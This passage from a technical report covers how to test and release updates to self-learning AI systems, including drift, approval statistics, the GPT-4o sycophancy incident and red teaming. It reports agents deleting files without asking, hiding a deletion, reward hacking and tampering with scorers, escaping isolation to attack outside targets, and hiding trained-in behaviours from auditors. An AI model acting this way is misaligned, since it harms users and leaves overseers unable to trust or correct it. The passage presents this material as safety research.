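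Reused tools and optimised workflows also led to unsafe behaviour. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of tasks in which a tool written for the first could be dangerous in the second. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. When the researchers optimised a workflow for coding performance, its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Although no single step looked unsafe to a reader, the new workflow generated three answers and tended to pick the most detailed, which for a malicious request could be the most harmful.

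In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models learn from memories of harmless tasks only. All seven became less safe. On a set of harmful web-browsing tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. Memories also make the prompt longer, which can itself degrade a model's behaviour, so the researchers replaced them with extra instructions of equal length. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 38%, compared with 51% with memories collected during use.

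They attribute most of the decline to the content of the memories, which nearly always record how to do something and hardly ever when to refrain. That fits their cases, but the figures somewhat overstate the loss of caution. In household tasks, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses arose because a memory had fixed a formatting error that used to stop the agent from finishing. Those agents had become more competent at a task they should have refused all along. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

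Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied skills, the written procedures that an agent saves for reuse. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Much later, somebody asks for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project, and the agent sends the files again. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All of them saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session of innocent tasks.

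Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were deliberately malicious, far more than most companies would see, and all the agents ran on the same underlying model. The results are therefore better evidence of how harm spreads than of how often it will occur. Checking each skill both when the agent wrote it and when it retrieved it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

### Why small steps can lead a long way

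Some of these changes were sudden and others gradual. Small losses in the drone's crack detector added up when testers compared each candidate only with the incumbent. Steady drift, measured by KL divergence, grows faster than the number of updates.

Suppose the coding agent's boldness varies from task to task in a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it deletes files without asking whenever its boldness exceeds 2. At first this happens on 2.3% of tasks. Each update raises the mean by 0.2. For two normal distributions with unit variance whose means differ by δ,

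KL = δ²/2

so each update costs 0.02 nats, the unit of KL divergence when one uses natural logarithms. After the first update, the agent deletes without asking on 3.6% of tasks, which a tester could miss. After ten updates the mean is 2, and it does so on half of them. The distance from the original is now 2²/2 = 2.0 nats, which is a hundred times one step and ten times the sum of all the steps.

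The divergence grows this fast only because every shift is in the same direction. If each update moved the mean up or down by 0.2 at random, the expected divergence after ten updates would be just 0.2 nats. But a learning loop uses much the same reward and learns from much the same users each time, so its updates are likely to go in the same direction.

Real agents may not drift this steadily. Shao and colleagues saw a gradual loss over 200 steps of self-training, but the refund agent's decline was abrupt.

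Measuring divergence from a fixed reference version keeps small changes from accumulating unnoticed, but an average can still hide a dangerous change. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves deletion, and an update makes the system ask before deleting in only 1% of those tasks, down from 99%. The divergence is about 4.5 nats on deletion tasks but only 0.0045 averaged over all tasks, well within a limit of 0.02. The developers should therefore measure divergence separately in the situations where a safeguard matters.

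### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Mix old examples into the new training data | Protects only what the examples cover |
| Anchoring | Penalise distance from the reference version | Blocks some useful learning |
| Freezing | Leave some weights untouched | Less capacity to learn |
| Removable adapters | Train an add-on that developers can detach | Detaching it also removes the improvement |
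| Expiring memories | Delete each lesson after a set time | Loses good lessons along with bad ones |
| Separate safety component | Check actions outside the main model | A second system to test and maintain |

Replay is the simplest of these, but it often repairs only part of the damage. When Qi and colleagues mixed 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 22.1%, which was still four times the rate before fine-tuning. Replay works better when the examples are selected carefully. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which an aligned model assigned high probability and deliberately misaligned models assigned low probability, then removed the refusals because these made the trained model less coherent. This gave the best overall results of the methods they compared.

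Mixing in good data can also hide the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt told it to format its answers as Python code. The harmless data had apparently taught the model when to behave well, much as clean examples exposed the trigger in the German-language experiment by Clarke and colleagues. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good examples worked much better. The rate under the Python prompt was 0.41%, though that was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. Anyone who uses replay as a repair should test the model in settings that resemble the bad data.

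Anchoring uses the distance penalty that Gao and colleagues tested against over-optimisation, measured here from the reference version. Training minimises

*L* = *L*ₜ + λ KL

Here *L*ₜ is the error on the new task, and λ sets how strongly training resists change. Kaczér and colleagues found that the penalty was effective against emergent misalignment. But it also hindered learning on a harmless arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's, because it applies to good and bad changes alike. They computed the penalty on the new training data. The coding agent's new data contain no deletions, so its developers would also have to measure the distance on some deletion requests.

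There is less evidence for freezing. The Qwen3.8 model that barely changed in the tests by Domingues and colleagues has an unusual design, and their training add-ons left one of the main information pathways untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. They suggest this as a possible reason for its near-zero score. But the training might equally have had little effect of any kind on that model, and that would not help a company that needs its system to learn.

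Developers can detach add-ons of this sort, such as LoRA, and recover the original weights exactly, which is why Afdideh and colleagues class them as modular changes. But an adapter offers no protection while it is attached, since Domingues and colleagues produced all their misaligned models with adapters. Detaching an adapter also doesn't delete any memories the agent saved or training data it generated while the adapter was attached.

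For memories, Shao and colleagues first tried a simpler fix, telling the agent to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently. The coding agent's rate of harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. Deleting memories should do more. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that unsafe responses dropped substantially when researchers removed the accumulated memory, and Zhao and colleagues found that safety did not recover on its own while the memory remained.

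Direct tests of expiry dates are hard to find, however, and the refund case suggests that expiry alone might not be enough. If each memory lasted 30 rounds, the memory of the original refund would be gone by round 90, but by then the agent might have granted more refunds and stored those ratings too. A company would also need to delete the lessons derived from a bad memory. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system called MemTX that could help because it records each memory's origin, validity and dependencies. Expiry also removes memories of justified refusals, which may be rare and are among the most valuable to keep.

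### Patching the safety component alone

All the remedies so far are meant to protect safeguards inside the learning system. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, propose moving safety judgements into a separate component that people can update without retraining the rest of the system. This goes further than the drone's fixed 30-metre rule, because the component can itself be a learned model.

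In one design, a Proposer suggests an action and a Safety Oracle returns a safety score with an estimate of its own uncertainty. A second uncertainty measure reflects how thoroughly reviewers have audited similar cases. An Enforcement layer follows a written policy that allows the action if the score is good and both uncertainties are low, blocks it if the score is bad, and holds it for review if either uncertainty is too high. When testers find a dangerous action that the Oracle accepts, reviewers check it against the organisation's written rules and engineers prepare a small patch. The patch goes out as a signed, numbered batch with its test results, and operators can roll it back.

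For the coding agent, this could be much faster than retraining. The company could patch the Oracle to reject unconfirmed deletions on the day it discovers that the agent has stopped asking about them. The agent would still try to delete files, and some tasks would fail until the developers retrained it. The patch could also miss a new method of deletion, such as a script that the agent writes and then runs. The company therefore needs to test the two components together whenever it updates the Proposer, even if the Oracle hasn't changed.

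Malomgré and Simoens built two demonstrations. In the first, a learned Oracle scored each of 8,000 points in a three-dimensional space and wrongly gave credit to 4,927 of them. Twelve rounds of patches removed all these errors and preserved all 783 points in the region it was supposed to accept. A simpler patching method had not finished after 25 rounds. The second demonstration used 15 draft replies to patients' messages. At first the system allowed six and sent nine for review. After two batches of patches, it allowed nine, blocked six and sent none for review.

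Both demonstrations measured success on the points or messages that the patches were meant to fix, so they show that the mechanism runs but not that it would handle new cases. The researchers do not claim production safety or clinical readiness. They also leave open how much human review would cost, which could decide whether a company can afford the design.

A patched Oracle can drift too. A batch may change the uncertainty thresholds, and each small relaxation might look reasonable to reviewers who want fewer interruptions. The Oracle therefore needs its own fixed reference version and thresholds that, like the drone's limits, the developers can't loosen.

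## Testing a candidate against the version it would replace

Testers compare a candidate with the incumbent or a reference version by running both on a limited number of cases, so luck affects the result. Reviewers deciding whether to release the candidate may therefore accept one that is worse than the incumbent or reject one that is better. Requiring stronger evidence makes the first mistake rarer but makes the second more common unless the testers also collect more data.

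Testing both versions on the same cases usually measures the difference between them more precisely than testing each on a separate set of the same size. Suppose the drone's current crack detector finds 1,900 of 2,000 cracked insulators and a candidate finds 1,920, a gain of one percentage point. If both examined the same insulators, only those on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose the candidate found 60 that the current detector missed, and the current detector found 40 that the candidate missed. The standard error of the difference is then about √(60 + 40)/2,000, or half a point, so the company can be 95% confident that the true gain is at least 0.2 points. If each version had examined a different set of 2,000 insulators, the standard error would be about 0.65 points, and the company could not rule out a slight loss.

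The company must also decide what happens when the evidence is weak. Suppose that, in a test of 200 insulators, the candidate finds three that the incumbent missed but misses seven that the incumbent found. Detection has fallen by two percentage points, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. If reviewers reject only candidates that are significantly worse, this one passes. Smaller tests let more bad candidates through under this rule. A non-inferiority test instead puts the burden of proof on the candidate, which passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than a margin chosen beforehand.

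### Bio-creep

Even a small margin lets losses add up over many updates, as they did with the drone's crack detector. If each update can lose one percentage point, ten approvals can take accuracy from 90% to 80%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in software that keeps changing after approval. They expected the problem to be worse there than with drugs because software is easy to modify. Their basic test is stricter than non-inferiority alone because an update must also be better on at least one measure. Performance can still decline, because a developer can give up a little sensitivity for a smaller gain in specificity, then do the reverse in the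 next update, leaving the model worse on both.

### Repeated tries

Even if every comparison uses the right baseline, a team that submits enough candidates will eventually get a bad one through. Testing at the 5% level means that a candidate with no real advantage has a 5% chance of passing. If a team submits 20 such candidates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

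1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A company that trained a new version every five hours, as Cursor does, would have about 1,750 candidates a year. If none were better than the incumbent, about 88 would still pass by chance at the 5% significance level, without anyone cheating.

The usual remedy is an error budget, which limits the total chance of a wrong approval across a series of tests. Testing each of the 20 candidates at the 0.25% level brings the overall chance back down to about 5%. At this stricter level, a test needs a little over twice as much data to have the same chance of recognising a real improvement.

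A related problem is that reusing a test set can inflate scores. Suppose 20 candidates all truly find 95% of cracks and their mistakes are unrelated. On the same 2,000 insulators, the best of them will score about 95.9% on average, by luck alone. Developers who choose that candidate and report that score will overstate its performance. If they then adjust later versions in response to the scores, the test set gradually becomes training data. Developers can avoid both problems by testing the candidate on fresh cases, collected after they have chosen it and stopped changing it.

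### Which earlier versions to compare with

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval rules, each with a margin of five points. In one simulation, the proposed updates slowly got worse by trading sensitivity against specificity. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the specificity of the last approved model. Sensitivity was almost the same.

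| Approval rule | Slowly worsening proposals | Alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest version led to bio-creep, as expected. Comparing only with the first version has a less obvious weakness. That version was at 69.7%, so it gave almost no protection once the model had improved to about 80%, and this rule approved about 42 updates, many of them harmful. A fixed reference version limits the total loss from the starting point but doesn't protect later gains. The organisation also needs to compare each candidate with the incumbent, and to adopt a new reference version after a large, well-tested improvement.

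The last rule in the table limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Each candidate must pass against the oldest approved version first, then against each later one, using only data collected after its submission. A variant of the rule gives developers extra budget when a version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark. It gives none for approvals alone, because developers could collect those by alternating between two nearly equal models.

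Strict rules delay good updates. Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose every proposal was four points better than the current model. Specificity ended at about 80% under all the rules that allowed updates, but its average over the whole period was 75.3% under the strict budget, 77.0% when they compared proposals only with the latest version, and 79.0% when they approved everything. For a model that detects strokes, those lost points could mean missed or mistaken diagnoses.

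A more serious limitation is that the guarantees depend on the ranking of the models staying fairly stable. In a simulation where it kept changing, the budgeted rule approved models that looked better only for a while and ended at 63.2%, when the original model would have scored 77.2%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that still control errors when the patient population shifts. Feng and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard, in which an automatic rule handles routine updates and experts carry out a full review every couple of years. That seems sensible for hospitals, but a system that changes every day would need the expert review much sooner.

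### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Testers can score a crack detector on stored photographs because the right answers don't depend on what it predicts. A policy that chooses actions is harder to score because the logs contain only the outcomes of the current policy's choices. Off-policy evaluation uses those logs to estimate how a candidate would have performed, without letting it act.

The basic method is importance weighting. It gives more weight to records of actions that the candidate would take more often than the incumbent did. If π₀(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the incumbent took action *a* in situation *x*, and π(*a* | *x*) is the candidate's probability, the estimated average reward is

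*V* = (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π₀(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is the reward in record *i*.

Suppose a website's incumbent policy shows advert A to 80% of visitors and advert B to 20%, at random. Of 1,000 visitors, 800 see A and 40 of them click, while 200 see B and 20 click, so the incumbent's click rate is 6%. The candidate would show A to 20% of visitors and B to 80%, so each click on A gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each click on B a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The candidate's estimated click rate is (40 × 0.25 + 20 × 4)/1,000, or 9%.

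That looks like a large improvement, but most of the estimate comes from just 20 clicks. Its standard error is about 1.8 points, which gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 6.1%. If reviewers accept a candidate only when its lower bound beats the incumbent's rate, this one barely passes. With one click fewer on B, the bound would be about 5.8% and the incumbent's rate 5.9%, so it would fail. (A more careful test would also allow for chance in the incumbent's rate.)

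Longer tasks make the estimate much noisier because the weights for each action multiply. If the candidate is 1.5 times as likely as the incumbent to take each of 20 actions, the record's weight is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example using 100,000 records of a simulated car learning to climb a hill, with rewards scaled so that the true average had to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted reward was 0.191, but a single weighted reward could in theory reach about 2.5 billion. A standard formula that allows for the largest possible value gave a lower bound on the true average of about minus 5.8 million.

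Their solution is to cap the largest weighted rewards. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. They chose the cap using a twentieth of the data and calculated a bound of 0.154 from the rest.

They also tested the method on a simulator built from a large company's website data, in which a policy chose up to 20 adverts for each visitor. The incumbent averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and the candidate's true average was about 0.086. With 2 million of the incumbent's records, the 95% lower bound for the candidate was 0.077, just high enough to pass. With 5 million records, the bound rose to 0.0803. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect this much data in days or weeks, but a hospital or a drone operator probably can't.

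*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a companion paper, turns the bound into a complete release rule. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to search for a promising candidate and the other four-fifths to test it once. If the candidate's lower bound doesn't reach the required level, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the existing policy stays in place. In the paper's experiments, the rule wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, well below the 5% allowed.

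That 5% applies to each round separately. The paper originally stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over *k* rounds was at most 2δ, where δ is the chance allowed per round. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to *k*δ. At 5% per round, this limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

### When estimates from logs break down

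Weighting logged results cannot show what would happen after an action the incumbent never took. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, note that large commercial systems often make the same choice every time in a given situation. In their example, the incumbent always shows products in one order, which the candidate would use only 10% of the time. The logs contain nothing about the orders the candidate would use the other 90% of the time, and standard weighting counts their reward as zero. The paper's partial remedy uses the randomness in what users click. This works for lists of products or videos if what people do after clicking depends only on the item they clicked, but it doesn't help evaluate a drone on a route it has never flown.

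Counting missing outcomes as zero is cautious if zero is the worst possible reward, because it makes the candidate look worse than it is. If the company is estimating a rate of harm, counting them as zero makes the candidate look safer than it is, because a manoeuvre that the incumbent never tried has no recorded crashes.

Weak coverage also causes trouble when no action is missing entirely. Testers can measure it with the effective sample size,

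*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ²

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of record *i*, whether or not it earned a reward. In the advert example, 1,000 visitors give an effective sample of only about 308. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this measure on rules that choose whom to treat within a fixed budget, such as which 20% of customers should receive an offer. It ranked the risk of error fairly well across different logging arrangements, but was weak at comparing candidates within a single log, which is usually all a company has.

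The largest errors in Li's tests came from not knowing the incumbent's probabilities. When Li replaced the exact values with estimates, the share of test settings in which simple importance weighting failed rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%. A poor model of those probabilities could also make the effective sample size misleading, so that risky estimates looked safe. "Doubly robust" estimates, which combine the weights with a prediction of each outcome, hardly got worse. Li's logs were artificial, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but the electricity company still has good reason to record the probability of each drone visit at the time.

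Estimates from past records can be wrong even when the probabilities look right. Doctors may choose a treatment partly because of something they notice but don't write down. If that factor also affects recovery, the estimated effect of the treatment will include the effect of that factor. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to allow for this. The analyst assumes a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors could matter and calculates the range of results consistent with that limit. If the range includes values below the current policy's, the hospital needs better data before it changes policy. The existing records can't show whether the assumed limit is right.

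All these methods also assume that the future will resemble the period the logs cover. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when it doesn't, and note that many companies retrain advertising policies every day because conditions change.

An organisation that wants to evaluate policies from logs should therefore plan the logging first. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the main trade-off. Concentrating on actions that earn high rewards reduces noise, but it may leave out actions a future candidate would choose. The port that sent some patrols to a random sector made this trade-off in favour of covering more actions.

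### Failures too rare to see

Averages can look excellent while a system occasionally does something terrible. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 clean test flights, the drone's breach rate could still be 1 in 1,000. A failure that happens once in 10,000 flights has only a 26% chance of appearing in 3,000 flights.

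Comparing two versions is harder still. Suppose a candidate doubles the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 trials. The candidate then has a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with 74% for the incumbent. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, testers would need nearly 200,000 trials of each version. If the failure is a serious injury, they can't run those trials on the public.

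Counting trials from earlier versions as evidence for a candidate is risky. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that evidence for one configuration can't be presumed valid after a material change. Waymo uses driving data from earlier releases, but only from those Favarò and colleagues describe as still "behaviorally relevant" to the new one. Someone has to justify that description for every update, because a small change in the code can cause a large change in behaviour.

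Limited testing works better when it concentrates on situations where failures are likely. Suppose a coding agent faces an ambiguous request to delete files in 1 task out of 1,000, and mishandles 10% of these requests. Ordinary testing would reveal about one such failure in every 10,000 tasks. If testers instead write 300 ambiguous deletion requests, they should see about 30 failures. If a later version handles all 300 correctly, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%, which means they probably cause failures in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 tasks overall. This calculation assumes that the written requests resemble real ones. The test also covers only a danger that somebody thought of, though adversarial search can find others.

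### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, failed in a way that a larger test of the same kind wouldn't have caught. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each, developers tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

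This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The candidate then went through four kinds of review. Offline tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Experts also talked to it, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, mainly in tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published behaviour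 guidelines discouraged it.

OpenAI launched the new model with good metrics, despite its testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

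OpenAI did test the combined model, so the interaction between the changes doesn't fully explain why reviewers missed the problem. The measures the reviewers trusted had much the same weakness as the training. Developers had rewarded the model for thumbs-ups, and the A/B test used thumbs-ups as one of its signs of success. A model that had learned to please users even when that was bad for them would do well in both training and the test. Adding more users to the A/B test would have measured more precisely how much people liked the flattery, but it wouldn't have corrected this weakness.

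OpenAI has since changed its launch rules. Behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if A/B results are good and the only evidence of them is a proxy measure or testers' judgement. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early and explain known limitations even for small updates.

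It is hard to decide how much weight a vague complaint deserves. The testers were right in April 2025, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about every update, letting them block releases would stop all updates. A company could check how reliable their unease is by having them write down specific predictions before each launch and comparing those with what happens. It could also run another test when testers are uneasy. Comparing how the candidate and the incumbent respond in a few hundred conversations where users describe bad plans would probably have exposed the change before the launch.

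### Waymo's twelve criteria

No test result settles by itself whether a system is good enough to release. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of automated-driving testing at several companies, found that the most basic difficulty was deciding when the evidence was sufficient. Participants reported no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria. Waymo has published the most detailed answer so far. Reviewers apply these twelve criteria before Waymo releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces new vehicles:

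| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Performance in conflicts that other road users start, against a behavioural benchmark such as an attentive human driver |
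| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, against human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios and predicted rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new kinds turn up |
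| Conservative severity estimates | Known bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether risks above "very low" have been reviewed and resolved on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can find new dangers and suspend the service if necessary |

Several of these criteria address the weaknesses of averages. Reviewers look at severe injuries separately, because a large fall in minor scrapes could hide them in a single collision rate. They also track how often new dangerous situations turn up, which gives some idea of how many remain undiscovered. Other criteria concern the company's own work, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses.

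Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to lower a standard after seeing a disappointing result. The expert responsible for each method recommends targets and later reports on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The board can limit a release to certain cities or cap the number of miles when the evidence supports only limited use.

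The process still depends on judgement, as OpenAI's did. Favarò and colleagues explain that no criterion formally outranks the others, though a single event has blocked a deployment. Combining the evidence this way lets reviewers notice a pattern that no individual measure shows, but it also lets them explain away a bad result. Waymo doesn't publish its numerical targets, so when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, outsiders couldn't tell whether the software had missed a target or the target had been too low.

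Waymo often adds a new criterion to its review for information only, and may make it a formal requirement once the method has matured. This approach might have helped OpenAI. It had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, such as emotional reliance, but their work hadn't yet become part of the launch process. Even an experimental sycophancy score would have given the people deciding on the launch a number to compare with the A/B results.

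Any process like Waymo's also needs a rule for which updates must go through it. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch. A full review of every minor change would be too slow for most companies, but they can run a short, fixed set of comparisons on every update and send any candidate that behaves unexpectedly to the full review. The developers who made a change shouldn't decide whether it is too small to check.

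## Red teaming an update before release

A fixed set of comparisons finds only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for ways to make a system fail. A red-team tester looks at each response before choosing the next attempt, whereas an ordinary test runs a sample of cases and counts the failures. Suppose a coding agent asks for confirmation when a user tells it to delete a folder. An ordinary test would record a pass. A red-team tester might then ask the agent to free up disk space, or to write a clean-up script and run it, and would continue until the agent deleted something without asking or time ran out.

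Red teaming can find rare failures that a sample would probably miss, but it doesn't measure how common they are. If one attempt in 50 succeeds, users can reach the failure, but the share who will do so could be far higher or lower than 2%. Reviewers have to judge the failure by how much harm it could do and how easily somebody could cause it, by accident or on purpose.

OpenAI's expert testers were not looking for any particular fault when they tried the GPT-4o update. A red team that knew about the new reward for thumbs-ups could have guessed that the model might flatter people, and looked for examples.

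### From a list of changes to a list of attacks

The red team starts with a list of everything that changed, which it should check against the actual configuration files in case the developers left something out. For each change, it writes down what the change could have broken and where to look. For the coding agent, the list might begin like this:

| What changed | What it could have broken | Where the red team looks |
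|---|---|---|
| A reward for finishing tasks sooner | Asking before deleting files | Long jobs in which deletion is one small step |
| A new disk clean-up tool | Leaving other people's files alone | Folders that several teams share |
| Lessons saved from earlier tasks | Refusing harmful requests | The same requests with and without the saved lessons |
| Nothing the developers know of | Anything | Wherever testers who haven't seen the list choose |

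An agent with access to shared folders could realistically damage another team's work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

The team attacks both the candidate and the incumbent. If the candidate deletes files without asking in 12 of 40 scenarios and the incumbent in 3, the update has probably made things worse. If the counts are 12 and 11, the fault is mostly an old one, and rejecting the candidate wouldn't remove it. The comparison is fair only if both versions get equal effort. An attack refined against the candidate will tend to work best on the candidate, so the team should develop half its attacks against the incumbent. It also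 helps if testers don't know which version they are attacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which the models had different random names for each participant, and a company could do the same with its two versions.

Past failures are a good source of red-team tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test based on recent incidents in which AI systems told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked real outside targets. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute recreated this kind of situation in a simulation where no action could reach a real computer. It switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity to see what the model itself would attempt. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6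 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute could tell that the problem was getting worse only because it tested the older models too. A company should also repeat its tests with the safeguards on, because that is the system its users will have.

Old attacks often work on new models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules, and succeeded over 62,000 times across 22 models. Their attacks also worked on models outside the competition, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

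Every confirmed finding should become a permanent test. In Malomgré and Simoens's design, a triage team groups the confirmed failures and ranks the groups before anyone prepares a patch. Grouping matters because developers can train an agent to handle one exact request without fixing the underlying fault. The coding agent's red team could save 20 variations of the request that led to the deletion and show the developers only 10. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, similarly keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data.

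### Attacks on the learning loop

An attacker who can't break this week's version may still influence next week's through the ratings, records and memories it learns from. The red team should therefore attack an isolated copy of the whole learning loop as well as the candidate version. Testers can pose as customers who coordinate their ratings, plant records in the training data or put a misleading lesson into the agent's memory, and then let the copy update. They record how much tampering it took to affect the update, which check detected it, and whether the company could trace and remove the effects.

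The copy has to be well isolated. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

Memory shared between agents deserves particular attention. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see each other's work. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped, but 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The habit carried over to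 a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

These agents had an unusually open invitation to cheat, so the rates may be lower elsewhere. But a company that leaves a bad solution in shared memory, even one marked as rejected, risks agents using it. The red team can test for this by placing a rejected cheat in the copy's memory and counting how many agents use it.

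The red team can also target the scoring system. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark around two ways an agent can raise its score without improving the model it is supposed to build. It can change the code that calculates the score, or use the held-out test data during training. Their benchmark logs which files each agent opens and changes, and the red team could use similar logs to check whether a candidate can reach the tests that will decide its release.

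### How much an audit finds

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting faults and seeing whether auditors find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

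With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many different passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The same technique gave no improvement when the investigator had to write the passages itself, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the wide variety of prompts.

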